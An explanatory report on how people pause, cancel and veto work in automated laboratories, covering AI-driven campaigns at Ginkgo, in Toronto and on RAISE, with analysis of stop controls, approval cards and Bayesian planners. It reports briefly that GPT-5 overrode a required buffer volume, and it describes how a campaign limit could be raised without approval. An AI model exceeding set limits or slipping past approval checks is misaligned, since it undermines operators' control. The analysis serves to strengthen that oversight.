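|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing | Up to 16 | 333 | 1.20% | 1.20% | 4 |
| Heating in a box furnace | Up to 8 | 403 | 4.96% | 4.22% | 17 |
| Heating under controlled gas | Up to 4 | 27 | 22.22% | 7.41% | 2 |
| Grinding | 1 | 2,818 | 4.19% | 0.99% | 28 |
| Diffraction | 1 | 2,658 | 4.74% | 1.20% | 32 |

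Together these tasks had about 274 errors over roughly 18 months, or about one every two days. About 190 did not make the task fail, but the machines did not necessarily recover alone, because the recovery routines that Fei and colleagues count are the ones that ask a person for input. They attribute the low recovery rate for heating and weighing partly to worn hardware and to new communication faults for which nobody had yet written a routine.

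Grinding and diffraction had 60 failures, each affecting one sample. The box furnaces had only 17, but each could affect a batch of up to eight samples, or as many as 136 samples in total. If the errors were independent and every sample in a failed batch counted as affected, a powder going through the box furnaces would have had a 7 or 8% chance of an unrecoverable error at some step.

All these failures set off alarms, as did the three in Sisson's account. If someone had loaded the wrong precursor into a dispenser, every task could still end as "completed" and no alarm would wake a student. Sisson also mentions no alarm for the A-Lab's best-known problem. In 2023 the laboratory reported dozens of new materials in *Nature*, and the journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The machines had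 done the work, and the dispute was about how to interpret the results.

### Pausing and draining a plate line in VWorks

Many biology laboratories work with plates of dozens or hundreds of wells. The instrument maker Agilent's VWorks software schedules the robots that fill and move these plates. Agilent's *Pausing the run* lists ways to pause a single run, pause every run, or stop new plates from entering while those already inside finish.

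"Pause all" opens a dialog in which the operator can continue, troubleshoot a device, abort the current task or choose "Finish, no new plates", a drain that lets plates already in process finish but admits no new ones. The operator can also right-click a single run in a list to pause it or stop new plates from entering. Anyone who wants to bypass the safety interlock and reach into the machine has to pause all the runs, because a robot could still be moving for another run if only one were paused. There is a separate emergency-stop button.

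A pause can itself spoil an experiment. When someone pauses one or more runs, the machine's orbital shaker stops, and the operator has to restart it from another program before pressing Continue. If the operator forgets, the plates will sit still when the protocol requires shaking, and the run could still finish and produce data. Agilent does not specify whether pausing one run also stops the shaker under plates that belong to other runs. If it does, a scientist could damage a colleague's experiment by pausing their own. The drain option in the dialog does not prevent this, because the dialog opens only after the pause.

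Operators also have to correct the software's record if they move a plate by hand or clear a blocked location during the pause. Otherwise VWorks may send a robot to collect a plate that is no longer there, or to put one down in an occupied location. The A-Lab has a similar weakness, because its database isn't updated when a student lifts a crucible off a jammed rack. Agilent's page does not specify how quickly a pause takes effect or whether a device completes its current movement first. A laboratory could test both with a plate of water before relying on the pause button.

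### Cancellation and priority in EOS

The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS) is open-source software from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Like AlabOS, it assigns each device and container to one task at a time. Angelopoulos, Baykal and colleagues write in *The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS)* that a person can also hold a device or container, which keeps the software from using an instrument while someone works on it. Requests for devices expire after a set time and the software must issue them again, so that two tasks don't wait for each other forever.

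Users can cancel a task, an experiment or a whole campaign through EOS's web interface. The user guide's overview of the interface does not describe what happens to a task that is already running, and refers users to a separate reference for details. The overview warns that the interface has no authentication, so anyone who can reach it can cancel or start a campaign. Users can also send commands directly to devices through the interface, bypassing the scheduler and the reservations. After a cancellation, such a command might be the quickest way to move a stranded beaker, but EOS would not check whether another task was using the robot arm.

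EOS's *Scheduling* describes two schedulers, both of which use a priority that users set when they submit a run. The simpler scheduler starts tasks as soon as it can and assigns free devices to high-priority runs first. The other works out a timetable for all the runs together. It primarily tries to finish everything as early as possible and considers priority only after that, so an urgent run may still wait if moving it forward would lengthen the whole schedule. The page does not describe a way to change priority after submission, so someone who wanted to move a waiting run forward might have to cancel it and submit it again.

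EOS can also keep a device or container reserved between two tasks of the same run so that no other run can take it. This hold ends when a later task takes over the device without renewing the hold, when no later task needs it, or when the run ends. The hold protects a half-finished sample while the run continues, but may not after a cancellation.

The developers' colour-mixing example shows how a cancelled run could disrupt the next one. Each run fetches a beaker, mixes colours in it, takes it to an analyser and scores the result. EOS's *Campaigns* advises that every run should leave the laboratory ready for the next, and the last three tasks do this by emptying the beaker, cleaning it and putting it away. If a scientist cancelled a run just after the mixing and EOS skipped the remaining tasks, a full beaker would stay in the mixer. The hold on the mixer could end at the same moment, and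 the scheduler might then offer the mixer to the next run. Whether this would happen depends on how EOS handles unfinished tasks when a run is cancelled. A laboratory could reduce the risk by writing a separate clean-up procedure and running it after every cancellation.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the system on this example with simulated devices. Three campaigns of 150 experiments each ran side by side in about two hours, roughly four hours less than running them in sequence. This is evidence that the scheduler can share equipment among campaigns, but the simulation could not show what happens when a beaker physically blocks a robot, and the paper does not discuss cancellation.

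### Protein reactions on plates

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published results from a much larger campaign. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins from cell extract, DNA and chemicals without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston prepared and measured the mixtures. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports a cost of $422 per gram of a test protein, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

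The campaign had six rounds, numbered from 0. A composition is one recipe, and each usually filled four wells on the same plate.

| Round | Plates | Compositions | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reworked the reagent stocks because repeat wells disagreed |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Began buying reagents that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Improved the DNA and the cell extract afterwards |
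| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and more data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored the designs in a new way |

The plates add up to 480, which matches the paper's total for GPT-5's designs. The compositions add up to 28,008, but the paper gives 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 compositions for the whole project, which presumably includes plates outside the six rounds. With four wells per composition, 36,000 compositions would be about 144,000 reactions, close to the paper's almost 150,000 data points.

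The project took six months, and the last three rounds took about three weeks each. A plate normally spent 20 hours in the incubator, but this could increase to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Some sets of plates were incubated with shaking for only six hours.

A scientist who rejects a design before its plate starts loses only the time GPT-5 spent on it. After that, the cost of a veto depends on how far the plate has got. A dispenser first adds a base buffer to the wells, and a machine that moves droplets with sound adds the ingredients that vary between recipes. A liquid handler then adds the DNA, and a bulk dispenser adds the cell extract. In the earlier recipe, DNA and extract made up more than 90% of the cost, so stopping a bad plate just before those two steps would save most of the money.

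Immediately after adding the extract, the laboratory shakes the plate for 30 seconds and takes a quality-control reading. Discarding the plate at this point would lose the ingredients but free an incubator slot for the next 20 hours. Pausing during incubation does little good because the reactions continue after the robots stop. Leaving the plate in longer changes the experiment, but need not ruin the result if the incubation time is recorded accurately. From round 3 onwards, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times as well as the intended ones. After the final reading, a veto can only keep the data from the model.

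The description of the workflow doesn't mention a command for stopping one plate midway, but Ginkgo's control software may well have one. A plate should be easier to discard than one sample in an A-Lab furnace, because all the wells travel together and the robot has only one object to move. But discarding a plate is a coarser veto, because a full plate holds 78 compositions and nobody can take one out of the incubator without the others.

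Two flawed designs got through to the robots. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than the permitted 20 microlitres. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the mixtures, and the reactions made no protein. People found both errors only after the plates had run. The quality-control reading checked that the reference protein was present and that the extract had been added, so it would probably have missed the second error.

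Smith and colleagues responded to the first error by adding a check to the software that validates each design. This is likely to work better than asking a person to approve every plate, because a reviewer would have had to read 78 recipes on each of 480 plates to find the two known mistakes. The software was already rejecting some designs, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. There may also have been flawed plates that the team did not find.

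People did intervene in other ways, mostly between plates or rounds. In round 0, GPT-5 criticised the spread between repeat wells in its notes, which was more than 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, found ways to reduce precipitation and diluted some reagents so the dispenser could measure them more accurately. The typical spread fell to 17%. No machine had reported an error, and the problem was visible only because each recipe was repeated in several wells.

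Repeat wells would not reveal a fault that affected them all equally, such as a weak batch of DNA. The laboratory reused the plate that supplied the DNA, so one bad source could affect many reaction plates. Rounds 3 to 5 averaged about four plates a day. If the fault first showed up in the final reading, after 20 hours in the incubator, three or four plates, with around 300 compositions in total, would already have started with the same DNA. The number could be much higher if the plates ran in batches, as they probably did. A scientist who spotted the fault at that point could still remove the plates that had not yet received their DNA.

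## A chemical screening campaign in Toronto: one approval and a change made outside it

In the Toronto campaign, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, the reactions were finished before measurement began. The protein reactions in Boston, by contrast, continued in the incubator even when the robots stopped. People in Toronto had pipetted the reactions by hand, shaken the plate for 16 hours and added a solution to stop the oxidation. The AI agent had proposed the plate design, but during the campaign it decided only which finished samples to measure, in what order, and which to measure again. Each measurement drew 0.2 microlitres from a well that held more than a millilitre, so a bad choice wasted instrument time but almost no material.

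A late veto would do little harm in this setting, though nobody vetoed a run. The researcher changed the campaign's limits about 20 minutes after approving them, and the software had no procedure for that.

### The plate and its limits

The aim was to find which oxidant best converts p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into a particular compound in the azo family, which includes many dyes. Six oxidant systems at four loadings filled 24 wells, and four controls brought the total to 28. Some oxidants consumed nearly all the starting material but made little product, so the agent could not rank the wells by how much starting material had disappeared. It had to judge from liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) data how much of the right compound was there.

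Before the campaign, the agent drafted a set of limits, and the interface showed them to the researcher on a card with approve and deny buttons. The card listed the objective, the candidate wells, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections, initially 20. The approved limits also fixed the injection volume and the metric for comparing wells. Denying the card would have left the plan as a draft.

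Software can easily enforce most of these limits. It can reject a well that is not on the list, or a 21st injection. But the objective is written in prose, and the system cannot check whether measuring a particular well serves it.

### Four controls

Liu and colleagues list four controls that people have over the agent, none of which interrupts a running injection.

| Control | What it does | When it takes effect |
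|---|---|---|
| Agent execution toggle | Gives or withdraws the agent's permission to execute | Before the agent's next action that would change anything |
| Campaign approval | Fixes the limits, once | Before the first campaign injection |
| Stop | Cancels the agent's current turn; a person can then abandon the campaign | During that turn |
| Emergency stop | Withdraws permission to execute, refuses new submissions and keeps new results from waking the agent | From the next submission or wake-up until a person releases it |

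The agent only sends requests, and the manufacturer's software runs the whole method by itself. The four controls act on the agent and its requests, so they cannot stop an injection that is already running.

There is probably also a chemical reason to let a running injection finish. Over seven minutes, the instrument changes the solvent from mostly water to mostly acetonitrile and back, which washes the compounds off the separating column one after another. Stopping early could leave some of them on the column and contaminate the next measurement. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per injection in their simulations, so waiting for one to finish should take about that long.

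Runs still in the queue could take up much more instrument time. If the emergency stop left a full queue of 20 runs in place, at 15 minutes each, the instrument could go on measuring for five hours after someone pressed the button. The agent's instructions were to submit one well per turn and wait for the result, which should keep the queue short, but the queue filled up at least once. Anyone who uses the emergency stop should therefore check the queue straight afterwards.

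Pressing Stop without abandoning the campaign would presumably not end it, because each finished measurement starts a new agent turn. Clearing the chat does not end the campaign either, because its records are stored elsewhere. Restarting the agent's service may not end it, since each turn reconstructs the state of the campaign from those records.

It is also unclear how much the execution toggle covers. Liu and colleagues describe it as a general control over autonomous operation, but their detailed list of permissions gives it only two functions: letting the agent register plates and submit single injections outside a campaign. If that list is complete, an approved campaign might continue with the toggle off. A laboratory could check this in a few minutes by turning the toggle off during an approved campaign on a plate of pure solvent.

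### What happened, and when

The agent submitted 11 single injections before the campaign existed. It tried to submit one while the execution toggle was off, and the software refused. The agent then posted its request in the project room so the researcher could review it and enable execution. The researcher took three control actions in the first 52 minutes of the log, presumably enabling execution, approving the campaign and changing its limits.

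About 20 minutes after the approval, the researcher asked for every well on the plate to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. From then on, the agent could choose the order of the wells and which to repeat, but it could no longer leave any out.

The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it would have fitted within the original limit. Sixteen went to previously unmeasured wells, and the other four were repeat injections of B2 (twice), E2 and F2. The extra allowance would have mattered only at the end, when the researcher asked to requeue B2 and C4. The software rejected the request for B2 because someone was operating the instrument directly, and the log shows no further injection of C4.

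The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. The agent submitted 13 wells during that time and analysed 16 results. The average interval between submissions was therefore about

$$\frac{8 \times 60 + 27}{13} = \frac{507}{13} = 39 \text{ minutes}.$$

This figure assumes the submissions were evenly spaced, though they may have come in bunches. It is also much longer than a measurement should take. In the simulated campaigns, each injection was assumed to take 15 minutes on the instrument, and the agent's reasoning added only about a minute. Other people's use of the instrument may explain part of the difference, but Liu and colleagues do not break the time down.

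The agent analysed three more results than the number of wells it submitted. If it analysed each result once, at least three of the results came from runs that were already waiting, in progress or finished when the quiet period began.

The researcher may have been watching the dashboard without writing anything. If nobody was watching, a silent fault at the start of the period could have spoiled all 16 results, four-fifths of the campaign. This is the kind of loss that the veto-delay estimate describes. The samples would have survived, but repeating the 16 measurements would have brought the total to 36, above even the raised limit, so the researcher would have needed another amendment.

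The agent noticed some real faults. People had added the same amount of a reference compound, acetanilide, to every well. If its signal was missing or weak, the sample had probably not reached the well or the needle properly, even though the instrument had finished its run without an error. The agent flagged B2 and C4 as possible failed transfers and F2 as a poor draw. Measuring B2 again was unlikely to help if the well contained no usable sample, so a supervisor could have justified striking those repeats more easily than any other runs, but the researcher wanted to try B2 once more.

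### Twelve refusals and no vetoes

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all within the first 52 minutes.

| Reason for the refusal | Count | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's execution toggle was off | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
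| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Computer beside the instrument |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Computer beside the instrument |

Refusals made up 2.6% of the tool calls (12 of 465), but that figure understates how often the agent ran into a check when it tried to use the instrument, because many calls only read files or analysed data. Ten of the refusals were for attempts to submit a well, while 20 campaign injections went ahead. That suggests the software refused about a third of the attempts, or about a quarter if the 11 earlier injections came from the same room. The table doesn't include the later refusal of B2 because it happened after the researchers had exported the log.

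These refusals came from interlocks, so none was a human veto. The one that depended on the toggle comes closest to a human decision, but the researcher had not yet given permission and so was not withdrawing it.

Most of the refusals stopped the agent from repeating itself (six) or from interfering with other work on the instrument or overfilling the queue (three). The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its budget, and none of the refusals concerned a well outside the approved list. This is good behaviour, but it means the physical campaign didn't test the checks on the approved limits against a real violation.

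Nobody used Stop or the emergency stop either. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested a campaign in which a preset condition pauses the work and a person decides whether to resume it. The study therefore does not measure how long a veto takes to take effect. All the interventions it describes gave the agent more to do, from enabling execution to putting the failed wells back in the queue.

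### More than a number

The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The software is also designed to reject a second set of limits on one experiment, which ruled out approving a second campaign for the same plate. The new limit therefore went directly into the campaign record, without the approval step.

The change caused no harm, and the person who wanted it was also the person who would have approved it. But the software checks submissions against whatever limit is in the database record, so anyone who can edit that record can raise the limit without using the Approve button.

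Raising the budget can also change how the agent works. After the campaign, Liu and colleagues tested this in 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections, using a simulated instrument that returned the stored measurement for each well the agent chose. With a budget of eight or more, the agent always identified the best well and typically measured it around the seventh injection. With a budget of 28, it worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st injection.

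They ran the 28-injection budget only once, so that pattern could be chance. Still, it's a reason to treat a larger budget as a change to the experiment and not as a clerical correction. A larger budget could delay a campaign's result, which matters if speed is a priority.

Because of the instruction to measure every well, the physical campaign could no longer show how well the agent chooses when it has to leave some wells out, so the researchers needed the simulations. The campaign did provide a complete set of measurements to run them on, which may be more useful than one live test. A supervisor who makes such a change should know that it also changes what the campaign can test.

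It could also have put the new instruction in conflict with the approved objective. In the simulations, the agent's objective was to minimise injections and skip wells with known outcomes. If the live objective contained a similar line, the agent would have been instructed both to save injections and to measure everything. A check that compares wells, methods and budgets would not detect this contradiction.

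### How safety laboratories change an approved plan

Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and food additives have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its rules on good laboratory practice in 1978. FDA's *Protocol and Conduct* presents the section on protocols, 21 CFR 58.120, alongside its international counterpart. A study must have an approved written protocol that states its objectives and methods. The laboratory must document any change to the protocol and the reason for it. The study director, who is responsible for the whole study, signs this record, and the laboratory dates it and keeps it with the protocol.

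The comparison with Toronto is only an analogy. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) covers safety studies that test a substance on animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of them to support applications to the agency. It excludes basic exploratory work on a substance's possible uses or its chemical characteristics. A Canadian screen of oxidants for making a dye falls well outside the rule, and nothing suggests that Liu's team broke any rule that applied to them.

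The rule would have allowed the researcher to raise the limit, but only with a signed document giving a reason. The published account gives no reason for wanting every well measured. Some of the other information survived, since Liu and colleagues reported both limits and the approximate time of the change.

International practice also distinguishes an amendment from a deviation. FDA's *Definitions*, using wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an amendment as an intended change to the plan and a deviation as an unintended departure from it. OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) adds that the study director should issue an amendment before the change happens, number it, and send it to everyone who received the original plan. The change in Toronto was intended, so in substance it was an amendment,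 but it was not documented as one.

It can be wrong to wait for a signature in an emergency. *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Case Studies* (Lanning and Chen, 2022) describes a toxicology study in which female macaques on the highest dose became seriously ill. At noon on the third day, the study director and a veterinarian decided to stop dosing them. The director drafted an amendment, sent it to the study's sponsor for signature and told the staff by e-mail. The staff withheld the dose that afternoon, and the sponsor and the director signed the amendment the next day.

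Lanning and Chen, who worked at the FDA but were giving their own views, use the case as an example of a quality assurance unit failing to identify an unauthorised deviation. The staff were right to stop dosing the animals without waiting for the form to come back, but the laboratory then needed to record that the change had taken effect before it was approved.

This suggests that laboratory software should let a person tighten a limit immediately and explain it afterwards, but require approval before anyone loosens one. The Toronto change loosened a limit, and it wasn't urgent, because at 39 minutes per submission the original 20 injections would have lasted about 13 hours.

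### Building an amendment function

An amendment function for a campaign like this one could simply show the researcher a second approval card with the old and new limits side by side, and keep a record of both after approval. FDA's rule for automated data entries is a useful model. It requires any change to leave the original entry readable and to show the reason, the date and the person responsible. The rule covers data, not limits, but a change from 20 to 30 is worth recording with the same care.

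| What to record | In the Toronto change |
|---|---|
| Old and new limits | 20 injections, then 30 |
| Any change to the objective | Measure every well, where the agent could previously leave some out |
| Reason | Missing from the published account |
| Who approved it, and when | The researcher asked for it about 20 minutes after the first approval; there was no second approval |
| Where it takes effect | The first submission under the new limit |

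The last row matters for interpreting the results, because anyone judging the agent's choices later would need to know which wells it chose freely and which it had to measure. The agent rereads the campaign's state every turn, so it would find a new limit by itself, but a plain notice of the change would make it less likely to continue with an old plan.

The function should also recheck the campaign before the new limits apply. Ten more injections would use very little sample, but at the average pace in Toronto they would occupy the instrument for another six and a half hours, and other people may have booked it. If the amendment adds wells, the software has to confirm that each one is on the register. A change of method would make the old and new results impossible to compare, so starting a new campaign would probably be cleaner. Only a person can check that the objective still makes sense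 with the new limits.

The Toronto software, like Bluesky, checks a run at submission, so a run already in the queue could go ahead even if it broke a newer, tighter limit. Suppose a researcher cut the limit to 15 injections when 13 were complete and four were waiting. The researcher would have to remove two of the four. The function would need to hold the queue and block new submissions while the researcher chose which two, or the instrument might start one of them first.

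Somebody also has to be available to approve changes. The OECD insists on a single study director at a time because staff might otherwise receive conflicting instructions. The director can be away briefly if people can still reach them, and the laboratory's management can delegate the role in writing for a critical phase. An overnight campaign could follow the same pattern, with a named deputy who may tighten the limits or stop the work but has to call the researcher before loosening anything. Under the OECD guidance, returning directors must find out what departed from good practice while they were away. In a campaign, that would mean reading the night's amendments before approving more runs.

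## A contact-angle campaign: how failed and struck runs can mislead the planner

In Toronto, the agent flagged a few poor measurements and the campaign continued. In another campaign, published two months earlier, false records of failed runs steered the planner away from the most promising mixtures. Nobody struck a queued run in that campaign, but a struck run leaves the same gap in the data as a failed one, and the laboratory has to decide what to record in its place.

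*La Agente Óptima* describes the campaign, which ran on RAISE, a platform that mixes liquids, images a droplet on a surface and measures the contact angle, the angle at which the droplet's edge meets the surface. A liquid that spreads out has a low angle, and one that does not wet the surface at all has the theoretical maximum of 180°. The aim was to find a mixture of water, ethanol and the surfactant sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS) with an angle within one degree of 65°. An AI agent set up the campaign, a Bayesian optimiser chose most of the mixtures, and a human operator approved a few runs at a time.

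| Stage | Runs | False values entered | Best angle by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 14 | One, for a mixture the platform could not make | 70.3° |
| Corrected campaign | 7 | Two, for measurements that failed | 68.6° |
| Clean campaign | 5 | None | 68.1° |
| Final single run | 1 | None | 67.8° |

### A false 180 degrees

The search initially covered ethanol from 0 to 60% by volume and SDS from 0 to 1%. After two starting mixtures based on the literature and two from the optimiser, the best angle was 70.3°, with no ethanol. The operator approved ten more runs, and RAISE rejected one with 60% ethanol. The platform combines two stock solutions and can only guarantee mixtures up to half the concentration of each, so the real ethanol limit was 50%. The operator had left this limit out of the instructions.

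The campaign program entered 180° for every failed run, whatever the reason. After it entered that value for the 60% mixture, the next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol, and none improved on 70.3°.

*La Agente Óptima* attributes this to the false value. After the operator supplied the missing limit, the agent rebuilt the campaign with the 13 valid results and without the 180° value. The next two suggestions moved to higher ethanol, and one of them, at 32%, gave 68.6°. This shift is the best evidence for the paper's explanation, but it was not a clean test because the agent had also lowered the top of the range from 60 to 50%. Still, a lower maximum alone seems unlikely to have moved the suggestions to higher ethanol.

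The rule that produced the false value was still in the program. In the next five runs, two measurements failed, both for mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best result so far. RAISE returned an error that included the words "retry experiment", but the program entered 180° instead of retrying. The planner therefore received both failures as ordinary results, even though the instrument had flagged them.

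The experimentalist found that the backlight had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the image software had trouble tracing the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent this during the campaign, and it had only the missing values to go on. When it reviewed the results, it still recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data rather than as a very bad result, so it could correct the record.

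With the operator's approval, the agent merged the two sets of results. The 31 valid entries included 13 duplicates because the corrected campaign had started with results from the original one. The agent started a third campaign from the remaining 18 observations without repeating any experiments. Under the new rule, the program would retry a failed mixture up to twice and then drop the suggestion without entering a value. The next five runs all succeeded, so the campaign never tested that rule. If the backlight had still been out of place, both retries might have failed too.

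The failures influenced one more decision after the false values were gone. When the operator allowed a final run, the agent chose 50% ethanol with 0.75% SDS, partly to avoid the high-SDS mixtures where two measurements had failed. If the backlight was the main cause of those failures, they were a poor reason to avoid high SDS. The final run still gave the best angle of the session, 67.8°, but nobody measured the high-SDS alternative.

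The improvement at the end, from 68.6° to 67.8°, was smaller than the noise in the measurements. Three measurements of one mixture earlier in the session ranged from 71.4° to 73.6°. The campaign is therefore better evidence that false values redirect a search than that removing them led to a better mixture. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients and recommended repeating the best mixture before drawing a chemical conclusion.

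### How Bayesian optimisation chooses runs

Bayesian optimisation is designed for experiments that are too expensive to run by the thousand. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes materials problems with 5 to 15 variables in which a single round can take days or weeks. As in Snapp and Brown's laboratory, an acquisition function uses a model's predictions and uncertainties to score the candidates. The planner runs the highest-scoring candidate, adds the result to the data and repeats.

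The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. A function called the kernel, $k(x,x')$, measures how similar two conditions are. Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, give the standard formulas for the prediction $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ at an untried condition $x$:

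$$\mu(x) = k(x,X)\,M\,\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,M\,k(X,x),$$

$$M = (K + \eta^2 I)^{-1}.$$

Here $X$ is the list of conditions already tried, $\mathbf{y}$ holds their results, $K$ contains the similarities between those conditions and $\eta^2$ is the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of past results, in which results from similar conditions generally count for more. The variance is high far from any past run and decreases near one that has been tried.

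The results $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the prediction but not in the one for the variance. With the kernel's settings fixed, recording a run therefore lowers the variance around it, whether the value is real or invented. A false 180° makes the neighbouring mixtures look bad and reduces the model's uncertainty about them. Planners usually refit the kernel's settings as data arrive, so an extreme value may also distort predictions further away.

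The size of the false value matters too. RAISE's optimiser was set to minimise the distance from a contact angle of 65°. The two starting mixtures were about 6 and 8 degrees away, and the false value of 180° was 115 degrees away. The optimiser's acquisition function was a version of expected improvement, which scores a run by how far it is likely to beat the best result so far. Mixtures near the one recorded at 180° would have scored badly.

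### Runs that share a queue

A planner that fills a queue has to choose some runs before the results of others are available. If it applied the same acquisition function to the same data three times, it would choose the same run three times. Pending-point methods avoid this by making temporary assumptions about unfinished runs.

The simplest is the Kriging Believer, which assumes that each pending run will return the predicted result. This leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the uncertainty near the pending run, so the next run tends to be elsewhere. Riegler and colleagues prove that for one common score, the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty, this method is equivalent to averaging the score over every result the pending run might give.

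Another option is to assume a bad result for each pending run until the real one arrives. *Pessimistic asynchronous sampling in high-cost Bayesian optimization* (2024) tested such placeholders in simulated campaigns and found that the campaigns needed about as many experiments as when choosing one run at a time, and sometimes fewer. Penalisation methods add no placeholder results to the data and instead lower the scores of candidates near pending runs. *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation* (2019) sizes each penalised area according to how steeply the results seem to change there.

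Riegler and colleagues doubt that most of this is necessary when machines finish at different times. Each new choice then follows a new result, and updating the model with that result is usually enough to make the planner choose a different experiment. In their tests, ordinary acquisition functions matched or beat the special methods, and penalisation could make the planner explore too widely.

Vetoing a run, by contrast, frees a place in the queue without adding a result. If the planner uses an ordinary acquisition function and nothing else has changed, it will choose the struck run again. A planner that uses placeholders may instead keep waiting for a result that will never come. The scheduler therefore has to report the strike to the planner as well as remove the run from its own list.

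### Striking one run of three

Suppose a planner searches for the reaction temperature with the highest yield, from 60 to 110 °C in steps of 10. Before any experiments, its predicted yield is 50% at every temperature, with a variance of 100. The correlation between the yields at two temperatures halves with every 10 °C between them, and the measurements have no noise. The planner scores each temperature by adding a tenth of the variance to the predicted yield, which is the score from Snapp and Brown's guide with $\lambda = 0.1$.

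One run at 60 °C has given a yield of 58%. The planner now fills a queue of three, using the Kriging Believer.

| Queued run | Predicted yield | Variance | Score when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 54.0% | 75.0 | 61.5 |
| 90 °C | 51.0% | 93.8 | 60.4 |
| 110 °C | 50.3% | 93.8 | 59.6 |

The planner skips 80 °C because the pending run at 70 °C has already reduced the uncertainty at 80 °C. It chooses 110 °C on the assumption that 90 °C will be measured.

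A scientist strikes the 90 °C run after the 70 °C run has begun. The laboratory can keep 110 °C in the queue or rerun the planner. With 90 °C excluded, the best replacement is 100 °C, which scores 60.3 against 60.2 for 110 °C and covers part of the gap left by the struck run. The scores differ by only 0.1, so if the 110 °C vial is ready, it makes sense to keep that run. Replanning is more useful when a strike removes several runs or the main source of information about a region.

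If the scientist replanned without excluding 90 °C, the planner would put it straight back, because it still has the highest score.

Suppose the laboratory keeps the other two runs, which give yields of 57% at 70 °C and 54% at 110 °C. The planner's next step depends on what the laboratory records for the struck run.

| Entry for the 90 °C run | Predicted yield at 80 °C | Next run | What the planner has learned |
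|---|---|---|---|
| Still pending | 53.8% | 80 °C | It treats 90 °C as if someone had measured it |
| Missing | 53.8% | 90 °C | Nothing, so it proposes the struck run again |
| Infeasible | 53.8% | 80 °C | It must not propose 90 °C |
| A yield of 0% | 32.8% | 60 °C again | It expects poor yields from 80 to 100 °C |
| A yield of 54%, the worst real result | 54.4% | 80 °C | It expects exactly 54% at 90 °C |

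The false zero does by far the most damage. When a temperature has recorded results 10 °C away on both sides, this model's prediction is 50 plus 0.4 times each neighbour's difference from 50. At 80 °C, that gives

$$50 + 0.4 \times (57-50) + 0.4 \times (0-50) = 32.8.$$

Without the false zero, the prediction would be 53.8%. The false zero lowers the score at 80 °C from 61.2 to 38.8, and 100 °C scores even lower, so the planner chooses to repeat the 60 °C run, which scores 58. Because the measurements have no noise, repeating that run adds no information, and the planner would keep choosing it. A real planner would probably stop eventually, because of noise or a rule against repeats, but it would have wasted runs by then.

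Entering the worst real result, 54%, leads to a sensible next run in this example. But although it is meant as a penalty, it slightly raises the prediction at 80 °C, because the planner assumed 50% at the start. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, show how predictions change with the value used to fill in failed runs. They also examine a separate classifier for failures, which avoids recording every failure as a bad result.

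### What to record

The right entry depends on why the run has no result. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the conditions the software commanded, those the equipment produced and those the instrument observed. They point out that a single score cannot separate a badly executed experiment from a badly chosen one, since both lower it. RAISE recorded the same number for a mixture that the machine could not make and for two good mixtures that it failed to measure.

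A known limit belongs in the search range. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends applying known restrictions, such as instrument limits and unsafe temperatures, before the planner scores any candidates. The 50% ethanol limit was already known, so no experiment was needed to find it.

Some limits become clear only when a run fails, for instance when a film peels off its backing under certain conditions. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) deals with designs that return no value when they fail. It models success or failure as a yes-or-no function, separate from the result. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) weights a run's score by the probability that the run will be feasible. If no candidate seems likely enough to be feasible, that method ignores the objective and searches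 for any condition that works.

Failed runs can also mislead a feasibility model, because labelling a run infeasible is safe only when its conditions caused the failure. If somebody had marked the two backlight failures as infeasible, the model would probably have lowered its feasibility estimate for other mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, and the planner would have avoided the same region for a different reason.

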